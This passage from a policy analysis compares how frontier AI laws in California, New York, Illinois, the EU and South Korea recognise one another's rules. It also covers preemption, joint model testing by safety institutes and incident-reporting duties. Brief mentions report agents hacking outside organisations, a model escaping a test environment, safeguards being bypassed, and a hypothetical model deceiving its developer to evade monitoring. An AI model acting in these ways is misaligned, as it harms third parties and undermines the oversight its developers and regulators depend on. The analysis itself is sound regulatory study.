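New York's clause covers only the duty to report incidents. A large developer using it would still have to publish its safety framework and transparency reports, file its ownership disclosure and send the state regular summaries of its internal risk assessments. Some descriptions make the clause sound broader. Cooley labels it "federal reciprocity", although the federal government gives nothing in return, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a federal rule as a substitute for New York's entire transparency standard.

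Illinois went further by letting a qualifying federal regime replace the state's whole Act, though the regime has to pass more tests to qualify. This provision is Section 17 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed as SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties that a federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act |
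| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits |
| How the state designates a rule | By regulation, if it chooses | By regulation, if it chooses | On a website, as a duty |
| Copies of federal reports go to the state | No | Yes | No |
| If the rule stops qualifying | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must revoke the regulation | Agency must update its guidance |
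| Law in force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

The audit test is the hardest for a federal regime to pass, because its audit rules would need to be at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The text that passed the first chamber also gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and requires a report on the developer's internal controls, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

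The test in Section 17 does not quite match Illinois's own audit. Illinois auditors check the framework duties in Section 10 of the Act, while Section 17 requires federal audits to cover both the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its incident reporting, which falls under Section 15. If Congress copied the Illinois audit, someone could therefore argue that the federal version was too narrow. The agency would probably read the test generously, since a framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

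It is also unclear how much of the Act a developer would escape. Section 17 treats a developer that follows the federal regime as complying with "this Act", which includes whistleblower protections and an annual disclosure statement with a fee. None of the tests requires the federal regime to include anything similar. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as replacing only the corresponding state requirements. The phrase "to the extent that" supports that reading, because a developer cannot meet a federal whistleblower standard that does not exist. If a court read the clause literally, employees in Illinois could lose whistleblower protection because of a designation made without considering it.

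### When a federal rule stops qualifying

California's clause lets the office decide whether to designate a federal rule, but the office "shall revoke" the designation if the rule no longer meets the conditions. New York's office has the same duty to revoke.

A change to either federal or California law could trigger revocation. The federal government might weaken its rule, for instance by exempting incidents during internal testing. Or California might tighten its own law, as the EU did with credit ratings. If the legislature cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to three, a federal five-day rule that had been stricter than California's would become looser, and the office would have to revoke the designation even though the federal rule had not changed.

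California's clause does not require the office to monitor the federal rule or act by a certain date, and it provides no transition period. Developers should still get some warning, because a California agency normally has to give notice and take public comments before it repeals a regulation.

Illinois has a weaker safeguard. If a federal rule stops qualifying, the agency must issue updated guidance on its website. But a developer's protection lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration, and the Act has no express provision for the agency to end it. A developer could argue that it still complies by following a federal rule that Illinois no longer accepts. A court might well reject that argument, since the protection depends on a "designated" rule, but California's wording avoids the question.

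### Only federal rules count

All three clauses refer to "federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents", so a developer cannot use them to rely on the EU's Code of Practice or South Korea's AI Basic Act. The states do not recognise each other's laws either, so a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours must still report it to California and Illinois.

No state appears to have designated a federal rule by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, published on 1 September, describes designation as a future step. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that any state could designate. The Illinois agency "shall designate" one or more qualifying federal rules, but there may be none to choose from.

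A future federal rule could qualify for recognition in one state but not another. If Congress set a five-day deadline for incident reports, California could accept it. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so their agencies would have to decide whether five days was "substantially equivalent", a phrase none of the laws defines. If they decided it was not, a developer would file one report for both the federal government and California, and separate reports in New York and Illinois.

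These state clauses could cover foreign rules as well as federal ones, because a state can decide by itself to accept compliance with a foreign standard. OpenAI had asked California to do so. A mutual recognition agreement between California and the EU would be difficult without the consent of Congress, because the US Constitution restricts agreements between a state and a foreign power.

### The bill that would have accepted the EU code

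In August 2025, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Governor Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California treat a developer as compliant once it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that this would avoid duplication, and that national bodies can run tests a state cannot, because some need sensitive information and national security expertise.

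The second argument is a good reason to rely on federal tests but a weaker one to rely on the EU's Code, because signing a code is a promise and not a test. No regulator could yet enforce that promise either, because the Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models was still a year away. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month with the much narrower clause on federal incident reporting.

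The idea returned in Illinois, where Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention.

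To earn the shield, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a transparency report. It also must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that had written a similar protocol could instead qualify by one of these routes:

- agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article on codes of practice
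- signing an agreement that let a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results

A separate provision accepted compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework. The whole Act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

This form of recognition had fewer checks than the three enacted clauses. No Illinois agency would have compared the EU's rules with the state's, and none could have withdrawn recognition if the EU weakened its code. The developer only had to *agree* to be bound by the EU requirements, whereas the enacted clauses protect a developer only to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Recognition through another state's law was stricter because it required actual compliance.

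Suppose a model helps an attacker release a pathogen that kills 300 people in Chicago, and the families sue the developer for negligence. Under SB 3444, a developer that had written a protocol and committed to the EU code could have had the case dismissed unless the families proved recklessness or intent. The developer might have succeeded even if it had neglected the code's requirements, because the bill required only the commitment. Under SB 315, which Illinois did pass, the families cannot sue for a breach of the Act itself, but they keep their existing rights, so an ordinary negligence claim could go ahead.

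OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The company backed a different bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for some harms to children. Two law professors also criticised the first bill's liability shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually require proof of intent or recklessness when a company's highly dangerous activity causes harm. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection in return for a weak requirement.

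These critics attacked the liability shield and said little about the EU code, so the bill's failure is poor evidence that American states reject foreign standards. But it suggests that recognition is harder to defend when a regulated company proposes it and would also benefit from another part of the same bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then on 22 May sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where new bills start. Pritzker signed SB 315 six weeks later. By then OpenAI's position seemed to be changing, and Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had seen where AI legislation was heading.

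In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules on cybersecurity and on monitoring models during development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, thinks such rules could burden smaller rivals but might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### The EU and South Korea

The EU AI Act has no procedure for finding a foreign frontier AI law equivalent. Its nearest provision, Article 39, covers foreign conformity assessment bodies. If their country has an agreement with the EU, they can carry out the same checks under the Act as EU-approved bodies, provided that they meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The Act's recitals encourage the Commission to pursue such agreements, but the EU does not appear to have concluded one for AI.

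Article 39 would not help a frontier developer because it concerns high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric tools, some of which need an outside body's approval before sale. General-purpose models with systemic risk need no such approval. Their providers evaluate the models themselves, and the Commission can check their evaluations or appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

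The Act's rules on codes of practice leave a little more room for recognition. A provider can rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is an official technical specification. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A Californian developer could include the safety framework it wrote for California in that evidence. The Commission would still judge each company's framework against EU duties, so California's own oversight would carry no legal weight.

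Article 56 also requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes. This could bring the EU's requirements closer to foreign ones and so make later recognition easier, but the article gives no foreign regime any status in EU law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a deemed-compliance clause in Article 34, which sets duties for "high-impact" AI, a category based on use in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. Korea treats a business as having met those duties if it has taken equivalent measures under other laws, as a presidential decree specifies. In Korean legislation, "other laws" ordinarily means other Korean laws, so the clause spares companies from duplicate domestic rules. Article 32, which contains the safety duties for models above the compute threshold, has no similar clause. A developer that has assessed a model's risks for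 California must still submit its results to the Korean ministry.

### How preemption differs from recognition

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law without requiring anyone to compare the two. Congress can preempt state laws expressly. Courts can also infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one.

Under recognition, the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough, keeps its own law and can enforce the federal standard itself. Under preemption, Congress decides, and the federal rule can be weaker than the state's. If Congress set a ten-day deadline for incident reports and preempted state rules on the subject, New York would lose its 72-hour deadline and its right to copies of the reports. Without preemption, New York could refuse to designate the federal rule and keep its own.

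The state clauses may also protect state laws from preemption. Morrison Foerster describes them as a possible "safety valve", because a developer that can satisfy the state by following the federal standard faces less conflict. A court would then have less reason to infer preemption, and Congress might see less need to preempt state laws by statute. This protection works only if the state designates the federal rule, and it does not work against express preemption.

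In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which would have expressly preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the affected laws as those related to AI development, which would probably include all three frontier laws.

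The draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

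This draft's twice-yearly audits would be more frequent than Illinois's annual ones, so it had a better chance than most of passing the state's audit test. But Illinois would have had no reason to apply the test, because the draft would also have suspended the state's law.

The later bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. One is the FRONTIER Act, identified as H.R. 9925 in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). State recognition clauses would matter most under such a law, since developers would otherwise have to follow both federal and state rules. A developer could follow the federal rules to meet whichever duties each state had designated, and would meet the remaining state duties separately.

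The White House has pursued preemption too. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The following June, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would trade protections for children and against deepfakes for some form of preemption, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

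The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since that December, and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, but an agency's regulation sometimes can if Congress has given the agency that power. The dispute is therefore largely over whether any existing statute gives an agency that power over state AI laws.

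Even if Congress preempted state AI laws, a company that sold its model in Europe and Korea would still have to satisfy the European Commission and the Korean ministry. Congress could separately recognise foreign AI regimes, as it did for stablecoin issuers in the GENIUS Act, but the dispute over the AI bills has mainly concerned the states.

Federal preemption could still disrupt recognition by a foreign jurisdiction. If the EU accepted California's oversight of frontier models and Congress then suspended California's law for three years, which California could not prevent, the EU would be relying on rules that nobody could enforce. It would have to assess the new federal regime or supervise the developers itself.

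## Do AI regulators have the common standards and mutual trust that recognition needs?

When the EU and the United States settled their dispute over clearing houses in 2016, they were comparing two versions of the same reform. G20 leaders had promised in 2009 to move standard derivatives into clearing houses and to require firms to report their trades. Both sides also used principles for running a clearing house that IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, and a committee of central banks had published in 2012. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has set capital standards for banks since the 1980s.

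None of these agreements was a treaty, but their members checked each other's compliance. In 2014 a Basel Committee review graded the EU's bank capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. Securities regulators also need each other's records, and under a 2002 IOSCO memorandum more than 120 of them have promised to obtain records for foreign counterparts and keep what they receive confidential.

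AI regulators have some common standards, most of them voluntary, and they test models together. They have no peer reviews, and foreign authorities often need the developer's permission to examine a model.

### Standards that companies signed

The closest parallel to the G20 commitments is a set of promises that sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. California, New York and the EU have since required safety frameworks by law. But the G20 commitments bound governments, at least politically, whereas in Seoul no state undertook to regulate anything.

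The G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through the Hiroshima process. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has collected companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. The answers describe a company's general practices, so a Korean official could not use them to learn whether a particular model can help someone build a weapon.

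Formal technical standards have a similar limit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, and auditors can certify a company against it. The certificate covers the company's procedures and gives no measure of what its models can do. European standards bodies are writing specifications for the AI Act, mainly for high-risk systems, but they have fallen behind. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until as late as December 2027, depending partly on whether the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

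The EU's Code of Practice may be the most useful common standard so far, because American companies have signed it. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with France's Mistral. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

### Do two institutes get the same result?

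A host state that accepts a foreign test result needs to know whether its own experts would have reached the same result. Nine countries and the EU have worked on this since November 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

In the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published their scores:

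| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The mathematics scores at first differed by more than five points, although all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After they fixed these differences, the highest and lowest scores were 1.6 points apart.

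The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. If a regulator restricted every model with an F1 score of 80 or more, it would restrict this model based on the American result but not on either of the others. (The F1 score combines how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.) For dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually the better guide, because an attacker can refine instructions too. A host state therefore needs to know how much effort the foreign testers put into getting the model to perform well.

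The second exercise, in February 2025, compared two open-weight models in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and other members reviewed the answers in languages they knew. Australia and Japan repeated some tests to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), human reviewers disagreed with the automated grading in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. For the cybersecurity tests, the members agreed on their instructions to the model in advance, so they avoided the long reconciliation that the first exercise had required.

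The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The institutes used two language models as automated judges. One disagreed with human reviewers about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, according to *International joint testing exercise*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human reviewers.

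The UK led the cybersecurity strand. Its institute, the EU AI Office and Australia's institute agreed on common settings, ran two open-weight models on hacking exercises, and then each varied different settings. Because they divided the work, the results are better evidence about testing methods than about whether three independent testers would get the same results.

Institutes' scores may not be comparable if they count repeated attempts differently. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that, on the easier set of 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and the other did so on 49%. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of its attempts. An institute that reports the average would give it 20%. An institute that allows ten attempts and counts any success would pass it about 89% of the time,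 since 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89. The two institutes could give their governments opposite impressions of the model even if both ran the test perfectly.

The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. In the full report, Model E did worse at higher "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are, while Model F was largely unaffected. UK AISI's web summary reverses the two models. The summary probably mislabels them, but a foreign regulator with only the summary could not detect the error.

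### Who ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise. The study relied on published documents, so it may have missed unreported work, and Canada may have preferred its role.

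Adan and colleagues also point out that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If Kenya relied on a foreign institute's Kiswahili results, it would be depending on some of the least reliable grading in the exercise.

None of the three exercises was meant to decide whether a model was safe to release. According to a November 2026 count by Adan and colleagues, the members have not published another since July 2025.

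In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), advises evaluators to score every model the same way, record each change to their instructions, and check automated grading against human judgement on a sample. This advice largely reflects the lessons of the joint exercises.

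The guidance, however, covers only tests that software can grade. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and how to interpret results. Frontier AI laws mostly concern these omitted subjects, since their drafters feared weapons and loss of control. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes agents as a priority for the next round of guidance.

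### Powers and staff

Banking supervisors can grade each other because each has a record to inspect. Most AI regulators have barely started.

The EU AI Office has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, request access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model withdrawn from the EU market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the attorney general has to sue to collect it. The state's law gives officials no right to test a model.

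The AI Office has used these powers cautiously. The European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal measures for when dialogue is not enough. In August it sent its first formal requests, which contained extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler reads this as a sign that the patient approach of the first year has ended. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

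The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, but it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A model still under test may not count as placed on the EU market.

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Giving every new post to those two teams would raise their combined staff from 72 to 110. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

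The American state agencies are harder to assess. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York gave the work to its Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising banks and insurers, but the department's new AI office has no record yet. A foreign reviewer would have less than a year of filings to review from California and none from New York or Illinois, whose laws are not yet in force.

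Technical skill and legal power therefore often belong to different bodies. UK AISI led or helped to lead all three joint exercises, but it needs companies' consent to test their models before release. The AI Office is unusual in having both legal power and testing experience. It was one of the three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

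### Secrecy and the June 2026 export directive

Regulators cannot share everything they learn from testing a model. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should explain their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about chemical weapons or ways of defeating a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help attackers, and the questions might end up in developers' training data, which would spoil the test. But the three institutes in the first exercise resolved their disagreement only by exchanging code and logs. For the most dangerous capabilities, a host would need a confidential channel for such evidence or would have to accept a conclusion without it.

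Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to a report that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

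The restrictions lasted 18 days. The department exempted certain trusted partners on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The ban had also covered people defending computer networks in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

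The order relied on a new legal basis. Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions since 2009 had said that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department that power, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department withdrew the order so quickly, the courts may never decide whether it could issue another.

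Foreign authorities later regained some access, but unevenly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to receive the model. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September and did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The directive explains at most part of the delay, since ENISA began testing more than two months after the directive ended. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which version of the safeguards ENISA is testing.

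The UK's institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although similar American bodies did, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The model has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to approved partners. The British government did not criticise the company and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

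Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that the AI Office would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos once it had its enforcement powers, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. The AI Office can use those powers against a company but not against the company's government. If it demanded a model while an order like June's was in force, the developer would have to break EU law by refusing or American law by agreeing, unless Commerce granted a licence. A host that had stopped testing for itself and relied on American results would be in a worse position, because it could lose its means of checking those results in a single day.

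### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The United States and the EU have no agreement to rely on each other's oversight of frontier models. Both remain in the institutes' network, whose guidance builds on a draft from the US standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) wrote in February that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for sound measurement.

Relations over enforcement are worse. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. The fine did not involve the AI Act, but the Commission enforces both laws, and most of the AI companies it supervises are American. At about the same time, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission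 to use its new AI powers "with confidence and resolve". Any early fine on an American AI company could therefore lead to a trade dispute, much as Swiss stock exchanges became part of a treaty dispute.

The United States and China are much further from recognition. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, without giving details. An incident channel requires little trust in the other side's supervision, because each government need only believe that the other's warnings are worth reading. Giving Chinese officials access to American models would require much more trust. One legal ground for the June directive was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as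 China and Russia would obtain the models.

### Can technical work build trust without treaties?

Those who think regulators have enough common ground can point to Basel, where bank supervisors built common standards without a treaty, and to the institutes' work together. Three institutes that disagreed about a mathematics score found the reason within weeks, and the members then agreed on their methods before later tests. They kept working together after the US administration changed in January 2025, and published their first guidance the following year. UK AISI argues that agreement among the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

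The opposing view is that governments increasingly treat the models as strategic assets, so cooperation will not extend to security matters. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the June directive may be the start of a wider move to treat AI development as a security matter. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American company for access to Mythos, and concluded that the AI Office must be able to test dangerous cyber capabilities itself.

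The UK is a close American ally and its institute is among the most experienced, yet the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1. This suggests that technical trust is not enough to secure access. But the refusal was one company's decision about one restricted model, and OpenAI made the opposite decision at almost the same time. ITPro reported fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, but a single refusal is not enough evidence of one.

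Both views are partly right. Joint work has produced agreement on how to run certain tests, and it could probably produce agreement on how to test agents. But it cannot secure access to the models, which companies and the Commerce Department control. A securities regulator that signs an IOSCO memorandum promises to hand over records that it has a legal right to collect. America's federal AI centre tests models by agreement with the companies, and California holds mostly documents, so neither could promise a foreign regulator much.

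Despite their rivalry, the EU and the United States reached a deal on the recognition of clearing houses after years of argument, because banks on both sides needed it. Developers' interest in selling to Europe gives the EU some of the same leverage, but the June directive shows that Washington will sometimes override that interest. Open-weight models are the main exception, since any institute can download and test them without permission. They made up most of the models in the joint exercises, but the strongest American models are not open-weight.

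## Would one frontier AI law pass an equivalence test against another?

When the EU assesses a foreign financial regime, it checks whether the rules are binding, whether the authorities enforce them, and whether the results match those of its own rules. No regulator appears to have applied these tests to a frontier AI law. In the mock assessment below, the EU applies them to California and Illinois, and the two states then apply them to the EU. Illinois is a better second case than New York because New York's law closely follows California's.

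Neither state would pass as a whole, mainly because neither has much supervision to show. Several of their duties could pass with conditions.

### The EU's two standards

Before comparing anything, the EU would have to decide what to compare it with. Article 55 of the AI Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. According to Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the provider must:

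- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents "without undue delay"
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 gives no deadlines in days and does not require outside evaluators. Those details are in the voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page does not list Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek as signatories.

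A company that does not sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) still owes all four duties, and must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's safety chapter acknowledges that even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

If the EU measured California's law against the Code, it would demand more of a foreign state than EU law demands of Meta, which declined to sign the Code. If it used only Article 55, almost any prompt reporting rule might pass. The most defensible approach is to treat the Code as a description of the results the EU wants and to accept other ways of reaching them, as the Act already does for companies that do not sign.

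### Which harms count

California and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The EU has no such threshold. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Both states cover the first three but not manipulation.

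Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes. A risk counts only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so discrimination by a hiring chatbot might not qualify, since weaker models can discriminate too. The experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to make this limit explicit. But when the Commission described the duties in July 2026, it still listed threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

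The $1 billion floor creates a separate gap. Suppose a model could help a criminal group rob five banks of $300 million each. No single incident reaches the floor, though the total is $1.5 billion, so a developer could leave the risk out of its assessment in both states. The EU would probably count it. The gap affects release decisions more than testing, because a test of whether a model can break into banks is much the same whatever the size of the theft. The developer and the two regulators could read the same result and disagree about whether to release the model.

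The Illinois bill, as passed by the first chamber, also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. A European host jurisdiction would have little reason to accept that exclusion, although EU law exempts AI systems used only for military or national security purposes.

### Incident reports

The Code sets four reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days, as Counsel Stack's copy of the law shows. Illinois allows 72 hours, as stated in both the bill text and the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), although CSIS reports 15 days.

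On speed alone, Illinois beats the EU in three of the four categories. But the laws also differ on which events a developer must report at all:

| Event | EU Code | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrecks a power station's control system; $200 million damage, nobody hurt | 2 days | No report | No report |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights; nobody hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
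| A user dies after following a chatbot's medical advice | 10 days | No report | No report |
| A model escapes its developer's control and somebody dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which materially raises catastrophic risk; no harm yet | No report | 15 days | 72 hours |

The EU's list of reportable incidents is longer than the American one but doesn't cover everything on it. The states require a report on a deceptive model before it harms anyone, while the Code's deadlines apply only after a breach or harm. Both states also require a warning to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

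The Code requires more than Illinois does after the first report. A signatory must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement", and lets the developer amend its report later. If the EU relied on reports made under Illinois law, it would hear quickly about some incidents but might never learn the cause.

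The EU might not learn of a report filed under either state's law. Both laws allow the reports to be shared with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but neither lists foreign authorities. Both states also exempt the reports from public records requests, so the EU would need the developer to send it a copy.

### Outside evaluation and penalties

The Code requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. Industry objected that the requirement went beyond the AI Act. According to CSIS, Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on risk mitigation, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

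California requires developers only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. Lawmakers added a stronger duty to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. Illinois requires annual independent audits starting in 2028.

An Illinois auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety framework, while an EU evaluator tests the model. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. Still, the audit would give the EU an outsider's account of whether the company ran the tests it promised, which the EU cannot get from California.

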